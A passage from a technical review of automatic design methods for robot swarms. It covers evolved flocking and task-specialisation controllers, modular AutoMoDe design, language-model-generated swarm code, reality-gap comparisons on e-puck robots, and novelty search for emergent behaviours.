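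For each version of the score, the team ran 30 searches of 6,000 generations. Each generation had 100 candidates, with 24 five-minute runs per candidate, so a single search covered roughly 137 years of simulated time. They then tested the best controller in 400 new runs with 5, 8, 11 or 16 robots.

| Score | Order | Number of groups | Share of robots in main group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
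| Global | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Global, alignment not rewarded | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Under the local score, the swarm split in almost half of the runs. Changing the weights of cohesion and alignment did not help, and the swarm always broke up quickly into small flocks. Reynolds's rules work well as instructions for a boid, but as a local score they fail to keep the group together because robots that have left sensor range no longer worsen any robot's score.

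With the global scores, the robots also drove in small circles for about the first 30 seconds, until they had found each other and lined up, and only then set off. The team had not asked for this behaviour, but it makes sense because the robots started at random positions, sometimes out of range of their nearest neighbour. The team discovered it by looking at the robots' paths, as it is not visible in the network's weights.

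The last row of the table shows that the parts of a score don't necessarily match the rules inside the evolved controller. The robots aligned almost perfectly although the score no longer included alignment, probably because a group that has to move and stay together does so most easily by facing the same way. They still had a sensor for their neighbours' average heading, so the result doesn't show that alignment would evolve without one.

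The figures come from the best of 30 controllers, tested at the swarm sizes used during the search. They are a reasonable forecast of how that controller would perform in that simulator, but too optimistic for the result of a single new search. The simulated robots also had no inertia, so they could change speed instantly. The team tried swarms of up to 40 robots in only three searches and regards those results as preliminary.

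### Evolving a division of labour

Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, evolved readable rules instead of neural networks. They based the task on leafcutter ants, some of which cut leaves and drop them from a tree while others collect them on the ground. Four simulated robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. The robots drove at 0.15 metres a second on the flat and a tenth of that speed uphill. An item dropped on the slope slid down at a metre a second and stopped in a "cache" at the foot of the slope.

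It therefore helps if some robots stay at the top and drop items while others stay below and collect them. To test how well this can work, the team hand-coded three fixed roles (dropper, collector and a generalist that does the whole job) and tried every mix of them. Two droppers and two collectors did best, bringing home an average of 144 items in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, four generalists did best.

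The team then removed these roles and evolved controllers from much simpler parts. A robot could drive towards a light behind the source, drive away from it, or wander. It could also pick up an item, drop it, or change an internal memory variable. A controller was a set of rules, each with three parts:

rule = preconditions × current behaviours × actions

For example, a rule might make a robot carrying an item drop it with probability 0.3 if the robot is on the slope and driving away from the light. The search could change the conditions, the actions, the probability and the number of rules. The method is called grammatical evolution because a formal grammar defines which rules are possible, and the genome records the choices that build a set of rules from that grammar. The score was the number of items that reached the nest, with no reward for dividing the work.

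In 13 of 22 searches, the final controller produced behaviour in which most items were handled by more than one robot. The best controller averaged 135 items. Ferrante and colleagues found no significant difference between its performance and that of the hand-written mix, but their test statistic of 2.01 just missed the usual threshold of about 2.02, so the evolved team may well have been slightly worse. None of the controllers they evolved on flat ground divided the work.

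Because the rules were readable, the team could work out how the best controllers operated. All four robots ran the same rules, and none had a permanent role. Robots at the source headed down the slope at random times. If a robot on its way back up came across an item in the cache, it took the item. Otherwise it continued to the top. The cache therefore regulated the division of labour, because robots stayed at the bottom when it was full and went up when it was empty.

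Reading the rules also ruled out response thresholds as the explanation for the division of labour. Biologists often use this explanation, in which an individual takes up a task once the need for it passes a certain level. Three of the eight best controllers used memory variables that could have stored such a level, but none of those variables did.

Some of the unsuccessful searches produced generalists, and some produced robots that drove badly. In two, the robots drove at a decent speed and most items passed through several robots, but few items reached the nest because the robots kept dropping them and picking them up again all over the arena. These teams would count as excellent specialists if judged by the share of items that several robots handled. If the designers had rewarded specialisation directly, they might have got a lot of this behaviour.

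The best controllers still worked when the team increased the swarm to 20 robots and enlarged the arena in proportion. One controller collected 103 items with four robots and 457 with 20, or 4.4 times as many items with five times as many robots.

In more recent work, the number of kinds of robot also evolves. *SwarmCoDe* (Wilhelm and Hughes, 2026) evolves hardware and behaviour together for simulated foraging. Each genome includes a number that sets how common its design should be in the finished swarm, so 50 candidates can supply a swarm of 200 robots. The algorithm scores a design by comparing how the team performs with and without it. Understanding such a swarm requires examining several controllers and the proportions in which they occur.

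### Assembling a controller from modules

Ferrante's team restricted the search to simple parts that they had written themselves. Modular automatic design takes this further, in that people write complete behaviours and the conditions for switching between them, and an algorithm then assembles these. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) introduced AutoMoDe, the best-known family of such methods. Its first version for the e-puck, Vanilla, has twelve hand-written modules. A later version, Chocolate, uses a stronger search algorithm.

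AutoMoDe produces a probabilistic finite-state machine, in which a switching condition takes effect only with a certain probability. The algorithm chooses which modules to include, how to connect them and what values to give their parameters. As in neuro-evolution, it simulates each candidate and scores the group's performance.

A state machine for gathering might need only two states, "wander" and "stay". A wandering robot stops when it meets others. A stopped robot starts wandering again with a probability that depends on how many neighbours it has, say 0.1 per second with one neighbour and 0.001 per second with five. On average, it stays about 10 seconds in a pair but about 17 minutes in a group of six. Because large groups last much longer than pairs, the robots gradually collect in a few large groups or a single one. A person can follow this reasoning from the diagram and see which probability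 to change if the groups break up too soon.

The case for limiting the search in this way comes from statistics. When a method learns from data, its expected squared error on new cases is

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average because it is too rigid to fit the truth. Variance measures how much its answer changes with the data it learned from. Ignoring noise, a flexible method with no bias and a standard deviation of 4 has a mean squared error of 16. A rigid method that is off by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, so it is more accurate despite its bias.

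In a doctoral thesis, Francesca compares the reality gap to overfitting, treating the simulator as the training data and the real world as the new cases. In these terms, a neural network has low bias and high variance. Modules have higher bias, because many behaviours cannot be built from them, but lower variance, because they leave the search less room to fit the simulator's quirks.

The comparison with statistics is inexact. More data usually reduces ordinary overfitting, because the training data and new cases come from the same source. A simulator, however, differs systematically from reality, so running it more times will not reveal how real wheels slip. The argument is a good reason to expect simpler controllers to transfer better, but it can't establish how much better or how simple they should be.

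Kuckling points out that restricting the search to a chosen set of modules also limits the missions a method can handle. If none of the modules lets a robot pick something up, the search cannot produce a swarm that collects items. Someone then has to write new modules, and if every mission requires this, the method is effectively manual design.

### How automatic the design is, and when it happens

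Researchers call these searches semi-automatic design when a person watches the results, changes the score or settings and starts again until satisfied, and fully automatic design when a person specifies the mission and then does not intervene. The flocking study was semi-automatic because the team added a reward for movement after seeing flocks stay in place, and replaced the local score after seeing flocks split.

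If a person has intervened in the design process, a good result is evidence about the resulting controller but only weak evidence about how the method will perform on the next mission, with someone else in charge. Francesca and Birattari therefore want researchers to test each method on several tasks without adjusting it for any of them. They found that researchers rarely did this.

Most design takes place before the swarm starts work, but in embodied evolution it continues on the robots while they operate. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) describe a typical loop in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*. Each robot runs its own controller and measures its own performance. When two robots meet, they exchange genomes. After a while, each robot selects from the genomes it has received, makes an altered copy and switches to it. No central computer compares the candidates, and the robots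 may run different controllers at the same time.

Evolving controllers on the robots themselves avoids the reality gap in one sense, because the robots learn where they work. It also lets them adapt when conditions change. But every poor candidate runs on a real robot, so designers have to exclude dangerous ones beforehand. Evolution is also slow. Francesca and Birattari describe an early experiment in which eight robots drew power from an electrified floor because their batteries would not have lasted long enough. A robot can only score a controller on what it can measure itself, which rules out criteria such as the number of separate groups in the swarm.

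Some versions have no explicit score. Bredeche and colleagues note that genomes still compete, because those that spread more widely have more descendants. A controller that seeks out other robots has more chances to pass on its genome, so robots might evolve to crowd together even if their task is to spread out and search. Behaviour is also harder to predict than when controllers are designed before deployment, because the controllers that engineers tested may no longer be in use a few days later.

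### Controllers written by language models

A language model can write a robot's program from an instruction in plain English, without evolution. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for groups of robots. The model first turns the instruction into a list of constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. It then plans the functions the program will need, writes them starting with the simplest, and checks each against the constraints. The system runs the program in simulation, and a second model that can interpret video looks for mistakes and suggests corrections. A person can also give feedback, such as asking for a smaller circle. In a demonstration, writing the code took about six minutes and installing it on real robots took about two.

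The team tested the system on ten tasks, including gathering, flocking, surrounding a moving target, covering an area and forming a line. Over 100 simulated trials of each task, with every trial starting from the instruction, the system succeeded in 81 per cent using OpenAI's o1-mini model. On six of the tasks with GPT-4o, it succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 37 to 40 per cent for three earlier systems. Without the video check, it still succeeded in 71 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how newer ones would perform.

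The language model succeeded more often when a person did part of the design. When Ji and colleagues varied the instructions, those that explained how the robots should behave led to success in 74 to 78 per cent of trials, compared with 56 or 57 per cent for those that gave only the goal. The standard instruction for flocking named cohesion, alignment and separation, which are Reynolds's rules, so a person had already done much of the work of turning the group goal into rules for each robot. For tasks such as forming a shape, the generated program also used a central computer to give each robot a place at the start, so those groups were not swarms in the strict sense.

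The tests of success have gaps like those in the six-robot example. A gathering trial passed if every robot was within 1 metre of its nearest neighbour, so scattered pairs would pass. A flocking trial passed if the robots stayed close together and followed similar paths, so robots that collided or stood still in a tight bunch would pass too. The system did not use these tests when writing programs, so the tests did not steer it towards programs that exploit these gaps, but some of the reported successes may not be what a customer would call gathering or flocking. Controllers that experts had tuned by hand still scored better on average.

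The team also ran the programs on real wheeled robots indoors. A motion-capture system replaced onboard sensors, tracking every robot and sending each one only the positions of things within 1 metre. Performance fell gradually as the researchers added errors to these measurements. The trials show that the generated code can control real motors, but they do not show that it would work with images from a robot's own camera.

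*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) gives the language model much less freedom. The model arranges behaviours from an approved list into a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that sets the order in which a robot checks conditions and tries actions. A conventional program then rejects any tree that is badly formed or contains an unlisted behaviour. This method resembles AutoMoDe with a language model in place of the search, but it does not score candidates in simulation before choosing one.

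Majeed and Majid worked with small models that can run on modest hardware. Without training or examples to copy, their chosen model produced no trees that could run on any of 50 test commands. After training on 2,063 artificial examples, 72 per cent of its trees could run, and 98 per cent when the prompt also included two examples. A tree would count as a success even if it made the robots freeze when the user had asked them to form a line. The team did not measure how often the swarm did what the user wanted.

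Other researchers use language models to generate control code while a swarm is operating. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) takes this approach, and *Auto-HSI* (2026) adapts it to individual human operators, with demonstrations on real robots. In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) are enthusiastic about this flexibility but point out that nobody can inspect code written during deployment before the robots run it. As a compromise, they suggest that people check a template beforehand and let the model change only a few of the template's parameters.

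Strobel and colleagues also doubt that language models remove the basic difficulty of swarm design. Training does not usually teach these models how individual rules produce group behaviour, so a program that makes sense for each robot can still produce the wrong behaviour in the swarm. They expect designers to shift much of their effort from writing code to writing prompts, as evolutionary design shifted it from writing controllers to choosing how to score them.

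### Reading a controller before running it

Neural networks are the hardest of these controllers to inspect. The flocking network has at least 70 connection weights, and no single weight represents "align" or "avoid". Its hidden neurons also retain information from earlier moments, so the same sensor readings can lead to different movements. An engineer can feed it chosen inputs and record the outputs, but this becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows.

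A state machine with a few named behaviours is much easier to read. Francesca and colleagues describe AutoMoDe's controllers as naturally readable by people. An engineer can list every state and every way out of it, and may notice, for instance, that a robot cannot leave "stay" once it is surrounded. The names can still mislead, because an algorithm selects a module for its effect on the score and may use it in a way its author did not intend.

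Generated code falls somewhere between the two. It has comments and meaningful function names, and programmers can test each part separately. But it can be long, and a function called "avoid collisions" may not avoid them in every case. Reviewing it takes work, which is easy to skip when the program took six minutes to write. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write and vary programs inside an evolutionary loop. In their tests, which did not involve swarms, the programs earned less reward on average than neural networks but were easier to interpret.

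Even a clear controller describes only one robot. The best rule sets in Ferrante's study have between 4 and 11 rules, and a patient reader can understand all of them, but none of the rules assigns a robot to the top or bottom of the slope. The team saw the robots divide into droppers and collectors only when they ran four copies of the controller together in an environment with a slope and a cache.

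## Controlled comparisons of design methods on real robots

If the statistical argument for modules is right, controllers assembled from them should lose less performance on real robots than evolved neural networks do. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 e-pucks in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. The networks performed well in simulation, but on the real robots they did only marginally better than a controller that drives at random.

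### Ten design methods and a random walk

The team compared nine versions of neuro-evolution based on four algorithms. The simplest, EvoStick, creates new networks by mutation alone and keeps the best 20 of 100 in each generation. CMA-ES, which is reputed to be among the most effective evolutionary algorithms, describes its candidates by a statistical distribution. xNES is closely related to CMA-ES. NEAT changes the structure of a network as well as its weights.

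The baselines were the modular method Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random time and drives on. The random walk is designed without any search, so a design method that can't beat it has failed.

The robots worked in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres on five missions:

| Mission | What the robots should do | Score |
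|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Total robot time on the more popular area in 180 s |
| Homing | Gather on a black area across the arena | Robots on the area after 120 s |
| Foraging | Travel between black "food" areas and a white nest | Round trips in 180 s |
| Shelter | Gather in a white area with walls on three sides | Total robot time inside in 180 s |
| Directional gate | Drive through a gate from north to south | Correct crossings minus wrong ones in 120 s |

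Each search could use up to 200,000 simulation runs. All methods used the same simulator, ARGoS, and nobody adjusted them for individual missions. The team ran each method ten times on each mission, which produced 500 controllers. They took the usual precautions against the reality gap by adding noise to the simulation and varying the robots' starting positions. They ran the robot trials in random order, kept every result and calculated scores from overhead camera tracking data.

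In simulation, every design method clearly beat the random walk, and the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate or sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks did significantly worse than Chocolate. The small differences between the neuro-evolutionary methods in simulation also disappeared, so the advanced algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick. An engineer choosing by simulation scores could easily have picked a network over Chocolate and got a much worse swarm.

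Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured the size of the loss for two of these methods on aggregation and foraging, again with 20 e-pucks. They defined it as

drop = (score in simulation − score on robots) / score in simulation

Scores fell from simulation to the real robots by an average of 29 per cent for Chocolate's controllers and 81 per cent for EvoStick's. With ten controllers per method and mission, the plausible ranges are 20 to 38 per cent for Chocolate and 74 to 88 per cent for EvoStick.

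### Overfitting or a poor simulator?

Hasselmann and colleagues think the networks overfitted the simulator. When the team compared the robots' movements, they found that real robots clustered more than simulated ones, mostly against the walls. Friction is the likely cause, because simulated robots slip along walls and past each other while real ones get stuck. The simulated robots drove in orderly circles, whereas some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because no two e-pucks have exactly the same sensors and motors. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together.

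The random walk scored about the same on the real robots as in simulation. Nobody had tuned it in simulation, so it could not have overfit to the simulator. If the simulator's inaccuracy alone explained the other controllers' changes in score, the random walk's score should have changed too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between one controller's scores in simulation and in reality. All the controllers in the e-puck study faced the same reality gap, but their performance gaps were very different.

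The random walk is good evidence for overfitting, but it tests the simulator only in situations that randomly driving robots get into. Because these robots spread out, and a blocked robot turns until its path is clear, they probably spend little time pressed together, when the friction model is least accurate. The simulator could therefore be accurate for a random walk but poor for any swarm that has to gather.

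Chocolate is a better test because its robots did gather, and they still lost less performance than the networks. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to Chocolate's smaller space of possible controllers, but the content of its modules may also matter. Every AutoMoDe behaviour except "stop" includes hand-written obstacle avoidance, so the robots may stay away from the contacts that the simulator gets wrong. People who knew the e-puck well wrote these modules, and their knowledge may have helped as much as the smaller space did.

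Networks without a hidden layer had 50 weights and networks with one had about 350, but the study did not find that the smaller networks transferred better to the robots. This suggests that a smaller search space is not enough to protect against overfitting, though the evidence is weak because almost all the networks did so badly on the robots that there was little room for differences.

Ligot and Birattari tested more directly the idea that controllers lose performance on real robots because the simulator is poor. In earlier work, they had changed the simulator's noise settings to create a second version, which they call a "pseudo-reality". Controllers designed in the original simulator could lose performance in the second much as they did on real robots. Performance can therefore drop even when the second environment is no richer or more complex than the first. But they had picked the second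 version by hand to reproduce the drop, so the result shows only that overfitting can produce such a pattern.

They then used the altered simulator for the design itself. The resulting controllers did no better on real robots, although they should have if the original simulator had caused the losses. The average drop was 25 per cent for Chocolate and 86 per cent for EvoStick, close to the 29 and 81 per cent with the original simulator. EvoStick seems to overfit whichever of the two simulators it is used with.

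Both explanations are probably partly right. A search can overfit only where the simulator is inaccurate, and ARGoS models friction inaccurately. But no simulator is perfect, and methods that depend less on a simulator's details lose less performance on real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues therefore recommend making the searches more robust, for example by stopping them before they fit the simulator too closely. They consider better optimisation algorithms a secondary concern for now.

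### People also lose performance

The earlier *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared human designers with two automatic methods, EvoStick and Vanilla, the predecessor of Chocolate. Five researchers with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each invented a task for 20 e-pucks. On the first day, each had four hours to write a controller for someone else's task in any way they liked. On the second day, they had four hours to solve another task using only Vanilla's modules. They could test their work in simulation but not on robots. Vanilla and EvoStick generated controllers for the same five tasks, taking about two hours and twenty minutes for each on a computing cluster.

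On real robots, the experts who used the modules did best overall, followed by Vanilla. Francesca and colleagues had expected the modules to hold the experts back. EvoStick and the experts who worked freely did significantly worse than Vanilla. The free designs had scored well in simulation, so their designers had not foreseen what would go wrong on real robots.

The ranking of the methods varied by task. When the robots had to cover as much floor as possible without losing contact with each other, EvoStick was one of the two best methods, and Vanilla and the free designs were affected most by the reality gap. When the robots had to cover the floor while avoiding black patches, all four methods scored within a few centimetres of each other. EvoStick's worst result came when the robots had to cover a white square and surround a black circle. In four of its ten runs on real robots, at least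 one of these areas ended up with no robots.

The people who set the tasks in this experiment had not helped to develop Vanilla and didn't know which modules it contained. This answers one objection to the e-puck results, that the developers might have chosen tasks that suited their own modules. But the rules allowed only black or white floor patches, a light and a few obstacles, all of which the modules could already handle. The modules could have been useless for a task that needed a different kind of sensing or movement.

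The evidence about human designers is weaker. One person produced each free design over four hours, so the comparison depends heavily on which expert got which task. The experts always used the modules on the second day, after some practice with the robots' programming interface. They also could not try their controllers on robots and correct them, as they would in normal engineering. The experiment was therefore a fair test of how well experts can predict a swarm's behaviour from simulation, but not of how good a swarm they can eventually build.

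Human designers did better in later data. Ligot and Birattari collected results for 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, and those made by people generally performed well both in simulation and on robots. The human and modular designs lost far less performance than the neural networks when moved from simulation to robots.

Modular design still needs experts to write the modules. In a doctoral thesis, Hasselmann therefore seeks a method that is as robust as modular design but requires as little expert knowledge as neuro-evolution.

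### Moving to a different robot

All these trials used e-pucks. *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues, 2024) compared two wheeled robots with equivalent abilities to find out whether the results depend on the robot. Copying the finished controller from one robot to the other sometimes worked, but running the design method again for the new robot gave better results.

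The team's preliminary study of 2023 used three e-pucks and three Mercators, which are about three times as large and as fast. The researchers enlarged the Mercators' arena to match. They used Chocolate and EvoStick to design 120 controllers for aggregation, foraging and exploring a grid, then tested each once in simulation and once on robots.

In simulation, EvoStick's controllers did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's did better when the team copied the controllers to the other robot, also in simulation. EvoStick had apparently fitted its networks so closely to one simulated robot that they did not suit a similar one. On the physical versions of both robots, Chocolate's controllers performed satisfactorily, while EvoStick's usually did not reproduce their simulated results.

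The researchers had developed EvoStick for the e-puck, and in simulation its e-puck controllers did better than its Mercator controllers. To the researchers' surprise, the Mercator controllers did better on real robots. The size of the drop in performance from simulation to real robots therefore depends on the robot as well as on the design method.

These trials extend the e-puck result to a second type of robot but not to a second simulator, since they also used ARGoS. The swarm was also very small, with only three robots. The networks still had trouble, which suggests that large pile-ups can't be the only cause of their poor performance.

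### Forecasting the drop without robots

Trials with 20 robots take a lot of time, so a reliable forecast would be valuable even if it only screened out bad controllers. The usual forecast is the controller's score in the simulator where it was designed, but overfitting inflates that score. Ligot and Birattari used their collection of 1,021 controllers to test whether an altered simulator gives a better forecast. Eighteen design methods had produced these controllers for e-pucks across 45 missions, using the same version of the simulator.

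They measured the error of a forecast as

error = ((forecast − real score) / real score)²

An error of 1 means that the forecast missed by as much as the real score itself, for example by predicting 20 when the robots scored 10. The square root gives the size of the miss as a share of the real score. The table shows this for the median controller in each group:

| Controllers | Original simulator | Altered simulator chosen by hand | Altered simulator chosen at random |
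|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51% | 64% |
| Neural networks | about 510% | 100% | 126% |
| Modular | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Written by people | 28% | 24% | 30% |

For a network that scored 10 on the robots, the original simulator would typically have predicted about 61. The altered simulators greatly reduced this error, but their predictions were still poor. Changing the simulator made almost no difference for modular controllers and those written by people, and predictions for these were still typically off by a quarter to a third.

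Averaging over 50 randomly altered simulators also reduced the typical error for all controllers, from 64 to 54 per cent. Using hundreds brought no further improvement.

Engineers often need to know only which of two controllers will do better. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of controllers, each pair drawn from a single study. The original simulator correctly predicted the better controller 47 per cent of the time and the altered version, chosen by hand, 54 per cent, so neither was much better than chance. For pairs from different families, such as a network and a modular controller, the altered simulator was correct 67 per cent of the time and the original 51 per cent. For pairs from the same family, neither reached 50 per cent.

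Engineers can therefore use the altered simulator to identify a fragile type of controller, but it helps little in choosing between two networks or two modular controllers. If they already know that evolved networks tend to lose more performance, the simulator is less informative than the overall figures suggest.

Researchers have started to use altered simulators in place of robots. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* describes tests of modular methods on 20 simulated e-pucks, first with the original noise settings and then with different ones. This is a useful check on robustness, but simulators can be wrong in other ways too. Changing the noise would not necessarily reveal a controller that depends on robots slipping along walls. Ligot and Birattari expect predictions from altered simulators to reduce the number of robot trials, not replace them.

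### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer trials show that neural networks can transfer to groups of real robots, but they do not repeat Hasselmann's comparison with modules and a random walk. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks for eight tasks with four reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust a controller according to the rewards it receives. They ran more than 200 trials on real robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. For many combinations of algorithm and task, the results differed negligibly from simulation. Some differed noticeably, but adding random errors to the robots' actions largely removed the difference.

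Hasselmann's team had also added noise to their simulation, but their networks still performed poorly on real robots. A likely reason for the difference is that Jain and colleagues' system corrects the robots' commands to prevent collisions, both in simulation and in reality, so the robots avoid the contacts that are hardest to simulate. Their main trials also used the best of five trained networks for each task. In several tasks the robots had different speeds or roles, so these teams were less uniform than a typical swarm.

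In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained networks to control robots by imitating demonstrations of group behaviour. A second network tried to distinguish the imitations from the demonstrations, and the controller was rewarded when it failed to do so. The demonstrations came either from a person directing simulated robots or from other trained networks. Kraus and Kuckling then tested the controllers on three TurtleBot 4 robots in five missions: standing still, driving at full speed, driving at a set speed, gathering and spreading out. The behaviours remained recognisable, except for one controller trained to spread the robots out, which had learned to gather them instead.

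Here too, collisions explain much of the difference between simulation and reality. The real robots, unlike the simulated ones, had a protection system that overrode the controller when a collision threatened. The system made the robots stop farther apart when gathering and slowed them in the full-speed mission, but it happened to improve the score in the set-speed mission. Kraus and Kuckling think transfer would have been better if the simulation had included this system.

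The missions were easy, though, and some of the controllers started out so poor that their performance could not drop much on real robots. In simulation, the controllers for spreading out were only slightly better than random ones, and those for driving at a set speed were worse. The team left foraging out of the robot trials, partly because the foraging controllers had already done poorly in simulation.

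In other areas of robotics, networks have transferred well from simulation to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks trained in simulation that control four-legged robots on difficult ground, and others that have beaten human champions at drone racing. Evolved controllers have also kept their performance when moved from simulation to small boats on open water. The 2021 result is therefore best read as a finding about particular design methods on e-pucks, and it remains the most thorough comparison of its kind on those robots.

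One way to improve transfer is to involve real robots from the start. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers measure the robots, put the measurements into a simple simulator, run experiments there and test the results on robots, changing either the simulator or the robots as needed. Hasselmann and colleagues had also built their simulator from measurements of real e-pucks, so measurement alone is not enough. They object to repairing a simulator after seeing controllers fail, because the repair may help only with those controllers and requires a person to intervene. Their objections matter for a fully automatic method, but much less for an engineer preparing one swarm.

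Much recent work still uses no real robots, or only a few. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) reports tests with 4 to 36 robots, all simulated, partly because training takes so long. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) also uses simulation to test how controllers cope with larger swarms and changed surroundings, citing the difficulty of large physical trials. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* included experiments with eight real e-pucks, but its larger swarms, of up to 48 robots, were simulated.

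Two related papers, both limited to simulation, examine what happens to evolved communication between two robots when the simulator changes. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) moves simulated e-pucks from a 2D simulator without realistic physics to a 3D one with friction, collisions and inertia. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) reports that the behaviour persisted but its function transferred only in part.

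## Searching for every group behaviour a simple robot can produce

The design methods tested on e-pucks all start from a task and look for a controller that performs it. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016) started instead from a robot's sensors, motors and computing power, and asked which group behaviours a swarm of such robots could produce. A complete answer would include unwanted behaviours, such as circling for ever instead of gathering, which engineers could then watch for.

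Most robots have too many possible controllers for researchers to find every group behaviour the robots can produce. Even the Kilobot, a very simple research robot, has 32 kilobytes of program memory, enough for far more programs than anyone could test. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a robot whose controller is just four numbers.

### A robot with a one-bit sensor

The robot has two wheels and a sensor at the front that reads 1 if another robot is directly ahead and 0 otherwise. The sensor does not measure distance, and the robot has no memory. A controller can therefore only set two wheel speeds for each reading:

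controller = (left₀, right₀, left₁, right₁)

Each speed ranges from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). With (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, a robot drives straight ahead when it sees no other robot and stops while it sees one.

In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues searched these controllers for the best way to gather a scattered swarm into one cluster. They tried 21 values for each of the four numbers, in steps of 0.1, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers. They tested each one in 100 three-minute simulations of ten e-pucks, for a total of about 111 years of simulated time. The score measured how far the robots were from their common centre, with later moments counting more.

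The best controller was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). Under this controller, a robot reverses along a circle with a radius of about 14 centimetres when it sees nothing and spins on the spot when it sees another robot. Driving straight towards a visible robot worked less well, although it seems the obvious way to gather.

To see why the winning rule works, take one moving robot and one stationary one. The moving robot reverses round its circle until its sensor points at the other robot, then spins until it loses sight of it. The centre of the circle lies to one side of the moving robot, so the spin swings the centre round and brings it closer to the stationary robot. If d is the distance from that centre to the stationary robot, R the radius of the circle and r the radius of the stationary robot, the new distance d′ satisfies

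d′² = d² − 4Rr

For e-pucks, 4Rr is about 214 square centimetres. If d starts at 50 centimetres, it falls to 22 centimetres, when the robots are close enough to touch, in at most ten circuits, or about 84 seconds. Gauci and colleagues also proved that two moving robots always meet.

They had no proof for larger swarms, but all 1,000 simulated runs, with 100 to 1,000 robots, ended in a single cluster. With 40 real e-pucks, every robot joined one cluster within 15 minutes in 27 of 30 trials. In two other trials, one robot was left out. In the remaining trial, the swarm formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the team restarted the robots.

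### Why good trials were not a proof

Gauci and colleagues also proved that no controller of this kind can guarantee gathering if the sensor has a limited range, even if the robots start in an unbroken chain of neighbours. If robots spin until they see another and then drive towards it, the middle robot in a row of three may see the right-hand one first and drive off, leaving the left-hand one spinning out of range. A high success rate is still possible. The real e-pucks nearly always gathered in an arena 4 metres long, although they could see only about 1.5 metres.

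*Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) proved that the best controller can fail to gather a swarm, even with unlimited sensing range. It had seemed likely that the controller would always succeed, whatever the swarm's size. The counterexample places the robots in pairs, back to back, with gaps between the pairs. Each robot faces outwards and sees nothing, so it tries to reverse and pushes against its partner. If the pushes balance exactly, no robot ever moves. A similar arrangement exists for any number of robots above three.

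Random starting positions are very unlikely to produce this deadlock, which is presumably why it did not appear in 1,000 simulations. It does not occur on real e-pucks either, because small slips and bumps upset the balance, so a little noise makes the swarm more dependable than the ideal version. In simulations by Daymude and colleagues, swarms tolerated small random pushes and a few per cent of wrong sensor readings, but larger errors stopped many of them from gathering within the five minutes allowed.

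### Rewarding novelty instead of success

The grid search covered the whole range of controllers, but it recorded only how well each one gathered the robots, so a controller that sends them round in a perfect circle just gets a poor score. Grids also quickly become impractical as controllers gain parameters. With a second sensor at an adjustable angle, a controller is defined by nine numbers, and a grid with 21 values for each would contain about 794 billion controllers.

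Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, which keeps the usual evolutionary loop but scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes the first use of the method for robot swarms, which still had to solve given tasks. Brown and colleagues set no task and used novelty search only to explore what robots with a one-bit sensor can do.

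The search needs a way to compare behaviours, so the team described each run by five measurements of the group: average speed, scatter around the centre, how unequal the robots' distances from the centre are, and two measures of how strongly they circle it. The novelty of a run b is its average distance from the k most similar runs so far:

novelty(b) = (1/k) · Σ distance(b, bᵢ)

Suppose there is only one measurement, k is 2, and earlier runs gave values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A new run at 0.15 has a novelty of 0.05, while one at 0.5 has a novelty of 0.35 and is more likely to have descendants.

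After 100 generations with 30 simulated robots, the archive held 8,020 runs. The team used a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups and looked at the most typical run of each group. They recognised five collective behaviours:

- **Aggregation:** the robots gather in one cluster.
- **Dispersal:** they spiral away from each other.
- **Cyclic pursuit:** they follow each other round a perfect, evenly spaced circle.
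- **Milling:** they chase each other round without forming a perfect circle.
- **Wall following:** they spread to the edge of the arena and slide along the walls.

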